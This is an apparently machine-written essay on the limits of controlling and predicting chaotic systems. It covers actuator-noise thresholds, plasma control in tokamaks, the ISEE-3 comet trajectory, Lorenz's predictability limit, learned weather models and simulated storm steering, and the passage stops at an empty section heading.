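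In their model an error grows by a factor a at each step, after the controller has pushed against it. The effect of a push is random, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the controller learns how well the push worked only by measuring the result. Pushing harder removes more error on average but adds more scatter. The best compromise multiplies the mean squared error by σ²/(μ² + σ²) before the error grows again by a factor of a². Control therefore keeps the mean squared error bounded only if

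a² < 1 + μ²/σ²

The table shows how the demands on the controller rise with the growth factor.

| Growth in error between corrections | Minimum information per correction | Largest tolerable scatter in the actuator (σ/μ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | 0.14 bits | 218% |
| 1.8-fold (logistic map) | 0.85 bits | 67% |
| 5-fold (one pinball bounce) | 2.3 bits | 20% |
| 25-fold (two pinball bounces) | 4.6 bits | 4% |

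When errors grow slowly, a controller can succeed with an actuator whose effect varies by more than twice its average. When they grow 25-fold between corrections, the actuator has to be accurate to about 4%. More computation can't compensate for an actuator that is too inaccurate for the growth rate. Ranade and Sahai prove that, even with perfect measurements and unlimited computation, the best strategy for any growth rate is to push in fixed proportion to the error.

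Knowing in advance how the actuator will behave does help, and Ranade and Sahai show how to calculate the value of such information. Some of an actuator's unreliability may come from the controller's ignorance, as when a coil weakens predictably as it heats up. A more intelligent controller could discover the pattern and correct for it, which would lower σ. Only the scatter that remains counts toward the threshold.

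The limit also depends on how strict the standard of success is. Keeping the mean squared error bounded is a demanding standard, because a rare but enormous failure can dominate the average. Ranade and Sahai define a looser standard that allows such failures as long as the system usually stays within bounds. If the actuator is too unreliable to meet even that standard, the error eventually exceeds any bound with near certainty, whatever the controller does.

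### Trading speed, foresight and force

The growth formula shows why quick corrections can make up for poor forecasts and weak pushes, as Branwen argued about pinball. If an error doubles every 10 milliseconds, a controller that acts every millisecond has to cancel only about 7% growth each time. One that acts every 100 milliseconds has to cancel 1,024-fold growth, which requires far better measurements and a stronger push.

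A slow controller can compensate by forecasting further ahead, but chaos limits how far ahead it can forecast. Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994), in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, considered systems that change as fast as, or faster than, a controller can measure them and respond. They calculated each correction one or more cycles before it was needed, and tested this method on the Hénon map. However, any measurement error grows during the delay. On the logistic map, an error of 0.0001 would grow to 0.01 in about eight steps, making the correction useless.

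Enough speed can even make measurement unnecessary. If someone shakes the pivot of a pendulum up and down quickly enough, the pendulum will stand upside down, a result that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza explained in 1951. When the pendulum leans slightly, the shaking pushes it alternately further over and back towards the vertical. These pushes would cancel out if the lean stayed constant, but the shaking also makes the pendulum wobble, so it leans a little more whenever the push is towards the vertical. That push therefore wins on average. The upside-down position is stable if

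a²ω² > 2gl

where a is now the distance the pivot moves each way from its midpoint, ω the angular frequency of the shaking, g the acceleration due to gravity and l the pendulum's length. For a 20-centimetre pendulum whose pivot moves one centimetre each way, this requires about 32 shakes a second, which a jigsaw can manage. The shaking responds to nothing and predicts nothing. It doesn't break the data-rate theorem, because it changes the system into one in which small errors no longer grow.

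Fusion researchers combine fast control with prediction. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas hot enough for its atoms to lose their electrons. The tall, narrow plasmas that researchers prefer tend to drift up or down, and they move faster the farther they drift, so the magnets have to push them back continually.

Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained a neural network in a simulator and then used it to control plasmas in TCV, a Swiss tokamak (*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, 2022). The network took in 92 measurements and set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It held plasmas of several shapes, and at one point held two separate plasmas at once. Conventional controllers could already hold a plasma, so the main gain was that one learned controller replaced a set of separately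 designed ones and made new shapes easier to try.

Some disturbances require an earlier warning. *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) dealt with tearing, a type of disruption in which magnetic field lines break and reconnect, letting heat escape. Its control system ran on the American tokamak DIII-D and could estimate the risk of tearing up to about 300 milliseconds ahead. The system adjusted the heating beams and the shape of the plasma to keep the risk low. This short forecast gives the beams and magnets enough time to act before the tearing starts.

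Holding a plasma for much longer doesn't require a much longer forecast, because the controllers keep correcting the plasma's state. In February 2025 the French tokamak WEST kept a plasma going for 1,337 seconds, more than 22 minutes, without anyone having to predict the plasma's detailed state that far ahead. In October 2025 Google DeepMind, whose researchers had worked on the TCV controller, announced a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems to develop AI control for SPARC, a tokamak larger than TCV that was then under construction.

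### Reaching a comet with leftover fuel

Sensitivity to small causes can also reduce the force that a controller needs. In the early 1980s NASA wanted to send a spacecraft to the comet Giacobini-Zinner, but launching one from Earth would have been expensive. An existing spacecraft, ISEE-3, was monitoring the solar wind while circling a point between the Earth and the Sun. It had a little fuel left, but not enough to reach the comet directly.

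The NASA scientist Robert Farquhar proposed using the gravity of the Earth and Moon to send the ISEE-3 spacecraft to a comet. According to *Alternative gravity-assist sequences for the ISEE-3 escape trajectory*, it left its original orbit on 10 June 1982 and later passed the Moon five times. HyperPhysics' *Comet Giacobini-Zinner* lists 37 engine manoeuvres and two close passes of the Earth over about eighteen months. The last lunar flyby, on 22 December 1983, was at a height of about 120 km, according to NASA. On 11 September 1985 the spacecraft, by then renamed the International Cometary Explorer, became the first to encounter a comet, about 70 million km from Earth.

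Ott uses the mission as an early example of targeting, in which a controller uses small pushes to steer a chaotic system to a chosen place. The spacecraft's motion under the pull of the Earth and Moon was chaotic, so a small change in speed at the right moment greatly changed its direction. Ott argues that the mission's success depended on this. Researchers later calculated a chaotic route from the Earth to the Moon that needs 38% less change in speed than the standard one.

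However, the mission needed more foresight than the method of Ott and colleagues. Farquhar's team had to plan months ahead and know where the comet would be in 1985. They could do both because few bodies appreciably affect a spacecraft's path, their gravity is well understood, and errors grow slowly enough for engineers to correct them. Planning ahead saved the mission fuel, whereas shaking the pendulum uses energy but removes the need for foresight.

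The 1990 method doesn't apply directly to frictionless systems, so *Controlling Hamiltonian chaos* extends it to cover them. A coasting spacecraft is nearly such a system.

The mathematician John D. Cook uses the term "optimistic fallacy" for the belief that chaos gives a clever enough agent enormous leverage everywhere. He illustrates it with a novel by Cixin Liu, in which a boy who hears that a butterfly can cause a hurricane decides that he wants to be that butterfly. His friend replies that everyone is a butterfly, and so is every raindrop and grain of sand. To cause a particular hurricane on purpose, the boy would need to know what all the other butterflies were going to do. Cook adds that an analogy from chaos theory would suggest that engineering such effects is impossible. He also rejects the pessimistic view that the whole world is unpredictable, since the sun will reliably come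 up tomorrow.

Sensitivity helps a controller when its own push is large compared with all the disturbances it can't measure. ISEE-3 faced hardly any competing disturbances, so Cook's warning does not apply to it. In the atmosphere, the effect of a single wing flap is lost among countless other disturbances of the same size. Cook suggested elsewhere that the most effective way to steer a complex system may be to change its structure instead of its inputs, as pinball designers did by adding flippers.

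### Where control breaks down

A weak actuator creates a point of no return. If an error grows by a factor a per step and the strongest possible push can remove an amount U, growth adds (a − 1) times the present error, so once the error exceeds U/(a − 1), even full force can't stop it growing. In the logistic example, with r limited to changes of 0.093, U is about 0.018 and the point of no return is about 0.023 from the target. The logistic map comes back by itself, so a controller that misses one chance can wait for the next, but a plasma that hits the wall or a ship that capsizes does not come back. In such systems the main benefit of intelligence may be noticing the problem early, while a weak push is still enough.

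Missing or unreliable sensors cause a similar failure. Ranade and Sahai's threshold concerns an actuator that pushes by an unpredictable amount, and *When multiplicative noise stymies control* (2016) extends the question to a sensor whose readings are multiplied by a randomly varying factor. These readings are least useful when the error is large, because their uncertainty grows with the error being measured. Better analysis cannot recover information that the readings don't contain.

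Control gets harder as the number of unstable directions grows. *Controlling Chaotic Dynamic-Systems*, by Romeiras, Grebogi and colleagues, extended the 1990 method to systems with more dimensions, so extra dimensions don't rule out control in principle. But the required information adds up across the unstable directions. If a thousand independent errors each doubled every step, the controller would need more than a thousand bits per step. Waiting for the system to drift close to the chosen orbit also becomes impractical. If a system wandered evenly through its range and had to come within 1% of the target in each of three independent directions, it would do so about once in a million steps. With ten directions, it would take about 10^20 steps.

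Engineers who deal with turbulence therefore often aim for less than full control. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) applies the information approach to turbulent flow along a wall, aiming to reduce drag by opposing the fluid's motion at the wall while the rest of the flow can stay turbulent. An aircraft designer can benefit from the lower drag without knowing where each eddy will go. How far such partial control extends to the weather is a separate question, since the weather has far more unstable directions and no comparable wall to act on.

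All the limits so far are for disturbances that nobody aims at the controller. An opponent can choose the worst disturbance and the worst moment for it. A random jolt big enough to throw the system off its orbit may be rare, but an opponent with enough force can deliver one every time. Opponents can also interfere with sensors, so the controller acts on false information.

Ranade and Sahai's strictest standard requires the system to stay within bounds with certainty, which is equivalent to letting an opponent choose the actuator's effect at each step from a known range. For errors that grow fivefold, the controller can meet this standard only if each push always has between 80% and 120% of its intended effect. If the effect varies randomly and certainty is not required, a standard deviation of 20% is tolerable, even though pushes will often fall outside that range. If the opponent can sometimes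 make the actuator do nothing, no controller, however intelligent, can guarantee that a system whose errors grow will stay within bounds.

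## How far ahead the weather can be forecast

Weather forecasters can't steer the atmosphere as a controller steers a plasma, so they depend entirely on prediction. They have also scored their forecasts daily for decades. This makes weather the best-measured example of a prediction horizon, and the best case for studying whether better reasoning can extend one.

### Lorenz's two results

Lorenz found sensitive dependence by accident. In 1961 he was running a simplified twelve-equation weather model on an early computer at MIT and wanted to re-examine part of a run. To save time he restarted the run partway through, typing in numbers from a printout. The printout showed three decimal places, while the computer's memory held six. The rounding errors were well under one part in a thousand, but they doubled about every four simulated days, and within two simulated months the new run no longer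 resembled the old one.

His 1963 paper reproduced the effect with only three equations:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(r − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − bz

Lorenz's equations describe a layer of fluid heated from below. The variable x is how fast the fluid turns over, and y and z describe how its temperature varies across and up the layer. Lecture notes from the ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, call the equations crude approximations even for that experiment. With Lorenz's settings (σ = 10, r = 28, b = 8/3), a small error doubles on average about every 0.8 units of time, however small it is. In ordinary chaos like this, better measurements always lengthen the forecast.

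Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed something stronger. Some fluids follow fixed rules and are still "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems", because beyond some point a smaller starting error no longer lengthens the forecast. The reason is that a fluid contains motions of many sizes, and errors grow faster in the smaller ones. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows:

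1. In three-dimensional turbulence, the speed of an eddy (a swirl in the flow) is proportional to the cube root of its size L.
2. The time an eddy takes to turn over is its size divided by its speed, so it is proportional to L^(2/3).
3. Suppose that errors filling the eddies of one size take about one turnover time to spoil the eddies twice as large. Each halving of scale then multiplies the time by (1/2)^(2/3), or 0.63.
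4. Let T be the time for the last and largest step. An error that starts in infinitely small eddies reaches the largest ones after T × (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …), which adds up to T/(1 − 0.63), or about 2.7T.

The series has infinitely many terms but a finite sum. Suppose, for illustration, that errors take five days to make the last step, from eddies of 2,500 km to eddies of 5,000 km:

| Size of the largest eddies that contain errors at the start | Time until errors spoil the 5,000 km scale |
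|---|---|
| 2,500 km | 5.0 days |
| 1,250 km | 8.1 days |
| 625 km | 10.1 days |
| 5 km | 13.4 days |
| 5 m | 13.5 days |
| Infinitely small | 13.5 days |

Observing the atmosphere down to 5 metres instead of 5 kilometres would extend forecasts by about three hours, and observing everything smaller as well would add less than two minutes. In ordinary chaos with errors that double daily, by contrast, every thousandfold reduction in the initial error adds another ten days. Lorenz calculated forecast limits of about an hour for individual cumulus clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest motions.

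The result depends on the first step, which critics have attacked. If an eddy's speed were proportional to its size, eddies of every size would take the same time to turn over, and the series would become 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which has no limit. Theorists expect roughly equal turnover times in two-dimensional flow, which the atmosphere resembles at large scales because it is thin and rotating. Rotunno and Snyder (2008), in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows with many scales of motion*, describe the main objection to the 1969 model, which is that it used a two-dimensional equation but emphasised results for a flow with the energy distribution of three-dimensional turbulence. Snyder (2004), in *On the predictability of flows with many scales*, had noted that predictability seems to be limited in three-dimensional turbulence and unlimited in two-dimensional. A dissenting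 paper, *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001), argued that in two dimensions the interaction of many eddies can even make the large-scale motion more predictable.

According to *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026), observations of the real atmosphere show the two-dimensional pattern at scales above about 400 km and the three-dimensional pattern below. The simplified argument still gives a finite forecast horizon for this mixture. The infinitely many small steps all lie below 400 km, where their times shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, and fewer than five doublings separate 400 km from 10,000 km.

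### Why the usual estimate is two weeks

The two-week figure is older than Lorenz's 1969 paper. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early global model and extrapolated from that rate. Two weeks is 2.8 doublings, so the extrapolation assumed starting errors about a seventh as large as errors can get. Halving the starting errors would have added five days to the estimate. The two-week figure therefore reflected how good the data were likely to be and was not evidence of a fixed limit.

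Modern estimates of the limit come mostly from identical-twin experiments. Researchers run the same model twice from almost identical starting states and time how long the two runs take to become as different as two unrelated days from the same season. In *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Zhang, Sun and colleagues did this with a global model with grid points 3 km apart, and also ran ensembles with the 9 km model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They concluded that the limit in the middle latitudes is about two weeks. Penn State, where Zhang worked, said that reliable forecasts then reached nine or ten days and that new technology could add four or five more over the coming decades. Other twin experiments that Vonich and Hakim cite put the limit at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

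Gaining those extra days would require a nearly perfect model and a starting state with about a tenth of the present error. Nedjeljka Žagar and Istvan Szunyogh questioned the method, partly because real models have errors of their own. In their *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020), Sun and colleagues answered that model error has no bearing on the intrinsic limit, the horizon that would remain with a perfect model. That is correct by definition, but anyone estimating the limit still has to use an imperfect model.

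No one can observe the intrinsic limit directly. Selz and Craig (2023) point out in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that doing so would require slightly disturbing an exact copy of the Earth and the solar system and watching it diverge from the original. The two-week figure rests on theory and on simulations that agree fairly well with each other.

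Today's forecasts have not yet reached this limit. Selz and Craig estimate that rapid growth from tiny errors would start to dominate only if starting errors fell to between 10% and 20% of their current size. Until then, most forecast error comes from large errors growing on large scales. Durran and Gingrich's *Atmospheric Predictability* (2014) reached a similar view from ensemble forecasts in which the starting errors were greatest at the longest wavelengths. Better data and models therefore still improve forecasts, as in ordinary chaos.

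### A day per decade, then learned models

As a rule of thumb, forecasts have gained about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast is roughly as good as a five-day forecast was ten years earlier. Much of the gain came from better measurements of the atmosphere's starting state. Satellites filled gaps in observations over the oceans, and forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere, once much worse than those for the Northern, became nearly as good. Forecasters also learned to estimate the whole state of the atmosphere by combining observations with a recent forecast, a process called data assimilation. Faster computers allowed finer grids, and researchers improved the formulas that approximate clouds and other processes too small for the grid.

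From 2022, neural networks began to match and then beat physics-based models on many standard scores. They learn from reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that uses a modern forecasting model to fill the gaps between old observations. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours ago, then uses its own output as input to forecast further ahead. *GraphCast* (2022) reports ten-day global forecasts in under a minute, and better results than the best operational single forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. The later GenCast produces a range of possible forecasts, and its developers reported that it beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97% of 1,320 measures.

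By 2026 learned models were part of routine forecasting, and ECMWF had been running its own, AIFS, operationally since 2025. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) chose four systems as the state of the art: the ensemble version of AIFS, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and NeuralGCM-ENS, a hybrid that calculates large-scale winds from physical equations and learns the rest. Once trained, purely learned models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than conventional ones.

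These gains matter to the argument about intelligence because the learned models usually start from the same estimates of the atmosphere as their rivals. Processing the same information better improved the forecasts even after meteorologists had worked on the problem for seventy years. But there may be only about five days left to gain, and most of that requires better observations. The learned models also have weaknesses that average scores can hide. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists problems with extremes that have no precedent in the training data and with the statistics of small-scale weather.

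### Do learned models contain the butterfly effect?

The two-week limit might be an artefact of the older models if tiny errors grow slowly in learned ones. Selz and Craig tested this in 2023 with Pangu-Weather, a neural network from Huawei. They ran Pangu and a physics-based model, ICON, from each of five slightly different starting states for 26 June 2021, a day with strong storms over North America. In one set of runs the starting states differed by as much as today's real uncertainty, and in the other the differences were a thousand times smaller.

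With realistic errors, the two models behaved similarly after the first day. With tiny errors, ICON's forecasts diverged extremely fast in the first hours, and the divergence slowed to the normal rate after about two days. Pangu's tiny errors grew at almost the same rate as its large ones. After three days, the wind variance among its forecasts was about 100,000 times smaller than among ICON's. If Pangu's error growth were realistic, the weather could be predicted as far ahead as one likes, given good enough data.

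The 2026 study extended the test to six learned models and compared them with ICON at four resolutions. In the finest ICON runs, with grid points 2.5 km apart, the variance grew about 100,000-fold in twelve hours, mainly where it was raining heavily, because storms amplify small differences. None of the learned models reproduced this in a physically consistent way. Pangu and Aurora showed no rapid growth. GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM showed some, but this was numerical noise scattered over the map, unrelated to rain. FourCastNet and NeuralGCM no longer showed rapid growth when Selz and Craig ran them on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip.

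Selz and Craig attribute the failure to the training data. Reanalysis never matches the true state of the atmosphere closely enough to show how a tiny error grows, so networks can't learn that growth from it. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a more specific cause when they trained networks on a toy atmosphere in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Networks that saw only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them best, and their errors grew about eight times more slowly than in the true system. Networks trained on everything reproduced the rapid growth, but their forecasts were about seven times worse.

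Pangu, which consists of four networks with different time steps, showed a similar pattern. Its 24-hour network gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and its one-hour network for only 2.0 days. The one-hour network's behaviour was closer to the butterfly effect, but it also has to be applied 24 times as often, and its mistakes add up with each use. The comparison therefore can't cleanly separate the effect of the smaller step from that of accumulated mistakes, and the toy atmosphere is better evidence.

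A model that ignores individual clouds has the advantage of not multiplying its own mistakes about them. But it can't predict what the real clouds will do, and they still affect the weather. The tests don't measure the intrinsic limit of predictability, because their reference is itself a simulation. They do show that slow error growth in a learned model is poor evidence that the atmosphere is more predictable than meteorologists thought.

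### Skill at four weeks, in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They asked whether some starting state, close to the official one, would have let GraphCast forecast much further ahead. To find it they worked backwards from what the weather later did:

1. Run GraphCast from the official starting state and compare the forecast with what happened.
2. Trace the error back through the network to find how each number in the starting state should change.
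3. Change the numbers slightly and run the forecast again, up to 100 times.
4. Lengthen the forecast by three days and repeat, until it covers 14 days.

They did this for 732 starting times, two a day throughout 2020. Ten days ahead, the average error fell by 86%, and every case improved by at least 77%. For 61 of the starting times, they extended the search to 32 days, using higher numerical precision. Those forecasts of the large-scale pressure pattern stayed useful for 27.5 days, by the usual criterion of a correlation of at least 0.6 between the forecast and actual departures from normal. The changes to the starting states were about as large as the errors analysts normally make, so comparison with the official states can't rule them out.

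Nobody could have issued these forecasts in advance, because the search for their starting states used the weather being predicted. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this, and present the result as proof that such starting states exist. They add that the forecasts followed the real atmosphere, not another run of the same model. If small-scale errors ruined the large scales within two weeks, no smooth starting state should have tracked the weather for four weeks. They think small scales may therefore affect large ones only weakly.

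This argument has some force, but the existence of a good starting state is weak evidence about the forecast horizon, because in any deterministic system the exact starting state leads to the exact future. The horizon depends on what happens when the starting state is slightly wrong. GraphCast is chaotic too, and its errors double about once a day. Over 27 days they would grow more than a hundred-million-fold if nothing stopped them first. Small, well-chosen changes can therefore steer the model a long way, much as small burns steered ISEE-3, and a search guided by the weather that actually followed can find them. It could build the later effect of thousands of unseen storms into the starting state. A forecaster, who doesn't know the later weather, would have to find the same state among an enormous number of almost identical ones.

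Vonich and Hakim also tested the corrected starting states in Pangu, where the error four days ahead fell by an average of 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Some of that gap arises because Pangu accepts only one of GraphCast's two starting times and uses a finer grid. The rest suggests that many of the corrections compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, then used hindsight again to make small changes to the network instead of the starting state. The forecasts improved by a similar amount, so a good fit to past weather can't show whether the starting state or the model was at fault. In another test, they accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved forecasts in both GraphCast and Pangu. This narrowed the difference between the two models' average gains from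 64% to 10%, so part of the correction may reflect real errors in the official record. The method could therefore make reconstructions of past weather more accurate. It doesn't show that anyone can forecast four weeks ahead, and finding such states in real time remains an open problem.

### Ensemble forecasts

Forecasters deal with unavoidable error by making many forecasts at once. ECMWF runs an ensemble of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states, which cover the likely errors in its best estimate of the atmosphere's current state. Ensemble methods also vary the formulas for processes too small for the model's grid. If it rains in Paris on Thursday in 30 of the 50 forecasts, the forecaster puts the chance of rain at about 60%. The forecast is well calibrated if it rains on about 60% of the occasions when forecasters give that figure, though they can't say in advance which ones.

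Ensembles also show when a forecast's details are no longer reliable. Suppose a day's temperature varies around its seasonal average with variance σ². Far beyond the horizon, a single forecast is effectively a random day from the right season, so its mean squared error is 2σ², half from the forecast and half from the real weather. Predicting the seasonal average gives half that error, σ². Averaging 50 of the detailed forecasts gives an error of about 1.02σ², because their unpredictable details mostly cancel out. At shorter range, the average keeps the features the forecasts share. This explains how ensembles can have some skill out to about 23 days, a 2015 estimate that Vonich and Hakim cite, even if single forecasts have a two-week limit.

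Learned weather models make large ensembles practical because they need little computation. In 2023 Selz and Craig used 16 hours of processor time for each experiment with Pangu, a learned model, and 1.3 million hours for their finest-resolution experiment with ICON, a physics-based model. They cautioned that a large ensemble is useful only if its forecasts spread apart realistically. GenCast starts each forecast from different random noise, and AIFS was trained with a score that rewards ensembles whose spread matches the real uncertainty.

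Chen and colleagues checked this in a five-day forecast from the same date in June 2021. At scales of 4,000 km and above, the spread in all four systems grew much as it did in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. At around 400 km, NeuralGCM-ENS started with less than a tenth of the physics-based spread, and its spread stayed too small throughout. The three purely learned systems started with about the right spread at that scale, but they moved energy between small and large scales incorrectly. One starting date is weak evidence, but the results fit the earlier tests. The systems do best at the large scales that matter most for forecasts a week ahead.

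### Predicting a season

It's easy to predict that next July in London will be warmer than next January, although nobody can say what the weather will be on 14 July. A season's average is more predictable than a single day because much of the random variation cancels out over many days, and because slow influences such as ocean temperature can make some kinds of weather more likely for months.

Suppose daily temperatures in some region vary around normal with a standard deviation of 4°C, and a warm ocean raises the average by 1°C. The chance that any one day is warmer than normal rises from 50% to about 60%, which is barely noticeable. Weather persists for a few days at a time, so a 90-day season contains perhaps 18 independent spells. The standard deviation of the seasonal average is then 4/√18, or about 0.9°C, and the chance that the seasonal average is above normal is about 86%, even though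 the chance for any single day is still only about 60%.

The method depends on predicting the slow influence. The best-known example is El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every few years and changes rainfall across much of the world. The ocean stores far more heat than the air and changes slowly, so its state this month is a good guide to its state several months from now. In 1986 Mark Cane, Stephen Zebiak and Sean Dolan used a simple model of the Pacific to forecast that an El Niño would develop later that year, and one did.

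Seasonal forecasts are limited because El Niño is itself partly unpredictable, and its effect on the weather is usually weaker outside the tropics, where ordinary variation from one winter to the next can hide it. Learned models may also be less reliable for seasonal forecasts than their ten-day scores suggest. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that training on coarse data removes some of the physics that controls how forecasts spread over weeks and months. They cite idealised experiments in which learned models with missing variables responded wrongly to a change in outside conditions.

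## Steering storms and preparing for them

Detailed weather forecasts fail after about two weeks, so nobody can plan around a particular storm months in advance. People might still avoid the damage by changing the storm or by changing what is in its path. Supporters of changing storms like to quote a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann: "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control."

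Von Neumann may never have used those words. MacTutor, a website on the history of mathematics, lists them among his quotations without a source. Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* traces them to *Infinite in All Directions*, in which the physicist Freeman Dyson recalls a talk von Neumann gave at Princeton in about 1950. The wording is Dyson's summary of what von Neumann hoped large computers would do for meteorology. Meteorologists have since achieved much of the prediction he hoped for, but very little of the control.

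### Seeding real storms

The most ambitious attempt to weaken real hurricanes was Project Stormfury, which the American government ran from 1962 to 1983. Aircraft dropped silver iodide into clouds just outside the eyewall, the ring of tall storm clouds around a hurricane's eye. The silver iodide was supposed to freeze supercooled water (water still liquid below 0°C), releasing heat that would make these clouds grow. A new eyewall would then form farther out, and the strongest winds would slow, as a spinning skater does when she stretches out her arms.

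According to NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, Project Stormfury's aircraft seeded four hurricanes on eight days, and on four of those days the winds fell by 10% to 30%. In Hurricane Debbie, in August 1969, they fell by about 30% on one seeded day and 15% on another. The experimenters attributed the failures on the other four days to poor execution or badly chosen storms.

By the mid-1980s these results looked much weaker. Observations of unseeded hurricanes showed that they contained too much natural ice and too little supercooled water for seeding to work. The observations also showed, as NOAA explains, that hurricanes often weaken naturally in the way the experimenters had expected seeding to weaken them.

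The National Weather Service's *Almost Science Fiction* says that proving seeding worked would have taken several hundred experiments. A rough calculation gives a similar number. If seeding cuts wind speed by 5%, and natural day-to-day changes in wind speed have a standard deviation of 15%, researchers need about 140 seeded days and 140 unseeded days for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level. At Stormfury's rate of eight seeded days in 21 years, that would take more than three centuries. A forecast good enough to halve the unexplained variation would cut the number of days needed to a quarter, so anyone who wants to control storms still needs good predictions, at least to find out whether the control is working.

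Cloud seeding for rain or snow has a better record, but only in suitable clouds. In 2017 researchers in Idaho watched on radar as snow formed along the track of a seeding aircraft. Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, write that such methods have had limited success, mainly because they work only where the air already holds more moisture than it can keep as vapour. They add that the implications for dangerous weather are unclear.

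### Steering simulated storms

Seeding is meant to overpower part of a storm. Ross Hoffman, an American atmospheric scientist, proposed using the storm's sensitivity instead, so that a small early change would grow into a large one. Scientific American's *Can Hurricanes Be Controlled?* describes his simulations of Hurricane Iniki, which struck Hawaii in 1992.

Forecasters look for the smallest change to their estimate of the atmosphere's starting state that makes a model agree with later observations. Hoffman used this method but replaced the later observations with the weather he wanted, which was the same hurricane about 110 km farther west. He found a small change, mostly to temperatures in the lowest layer of air, that moved the simulated storm more than 100 km in six hours.

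His group then looked for the smallest temperature changes that would reduce wind damage from Hurricane Andrew, which hit Florida the same year. *A 4D‐Var study on the potential of weather control and exigent weather forecasting* reports that the changes made the simulated storm much weaker but required a lot of energy. In *Using 4D-VAR to Minimize Property Damage in an MM5-Simulated Hurricane*, Hoffman, Henderson and Leidner called their approach "admittedly crude".

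Such experiments also gave the controller an unfair advantage, in effect exact knowledge of what the weather would have done without intervention. Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* that earlier studies treated one uncontrolled simulation as the truth, even beyond the time for which anyone could forecast the weather.

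Miyoshi and Sun designed a fairer test. They used Lorenz's three equations, whose solutions circle in one of two regions, the "wings" of a butterfly shape, and switch between them irregularly. One simulation played the part of nature, and the controller had to keep it in one wing without seeing it directly:

1. Every eight time steps, take noisy measurements of nature and update three slightly different estimates of its state.
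2. Run a forecast from each estimate.
3. If any forecast switches wings, compare it with one that does not, and use the difference between them to work out a small nudge.
4. Apply the nudge to nature at each step until the next measurement, then start again.

Each setting was tested in 40 trials, and a trial counted as a success only if the controlled system stayed in one wing for 8,000 steps, or about 106 circuits. With forecasts about four circuits long, nudges of roughly 3% of the typical measurement error were effective, even when applied to only one of the three variables. Random nudges were ineffective. Success was rare when the forecasts covered less than about two and a half circuits, so the controller needed forecasts of some length, though far shorter than the 106 circuits it kept under control.

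The task is harder than the figure of 3% suggests. In the runs with slightly larger nudges, each nudge was nearly 9% of the distance that the system moved in a step, and the controller could apply it to the whole system at once, which no one can do to the atmosphere. *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model* (Sun, Miyoshi and Richard, 2023) used small nudges to avoid extremes in a larger system that the controller observed only partially, but that system was also a toy model.

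Sawada and colleagues applied a related method to a simulated tropical cyclone. They ran 100 forecasts alongside a separate simulation that stood in for the real storm. Every hour for three days, the controller used forecasts for the next hour to select where to remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air within 500 km of the eye. It could not add vapour. The researchers tried six settings, ranging from drying almost the whole area to drying a few small patches. The storm weakened under all but the most restrictive setting. Removing vapour was most useful about 250 km from the centre, where drier air reduced the storms feeding the eyewall.

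An earlier study of cooling the ocean concluded that an intervention would have to cover about 100,000 km², but Sawada and colleagues think that less than 1,000 km² at a time might be enough if the place and timing are chosen better. However, their controller received hourly readings of wind, temperature and humidity from every second point of the model's grid, which is far denser than real observations over the sea. It also forecast the storm with the same model that generated it. They tested only one storm, did not measure how often the method succeeds, and state that their results do not confirm that it is practical.

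Newer studies use learned weather models to search for interventions faster. One, reported by Gizmodo, simulated nudges a week before Hurricane Sandy reached the American coast in 2012. The simulated nudges moved the storm's track by about 320 km and kept it mostly offshore. In the same study, nudges before the Texas freeze of 2021 raised the minimum temperature by about 10°C. The study used Aurora, one of the models in which Selz and Craig found no rapid growth of tiny errors. This is a serious weakness, because a model without realistic small-scale error growth can't show whether a nudge's effects would persist despite the other small disturbances in the real atmosphere.

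Physics-based models can fail too. In *Comparative Analysis of Black-Box Optimization Methods for Weather Intervention Design* (2025), interventions confined to a single grid cell were sometimes so strong that the simulation became physically inconsistent and crashed. The study's "real atmosphere experiment" is also a simulation, run from realistic conditions. Much of this work comes from Japan, whose Moonshot research programme aims to find ways of reducing the intensity of heavy rain by 2050. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) describes that goal and tests its interventions in a learned forecasting model. So far, researchers have changed precipitation in some real clouds but have steered hurricanes only in computer simulations.

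### What it would cost to change the weather

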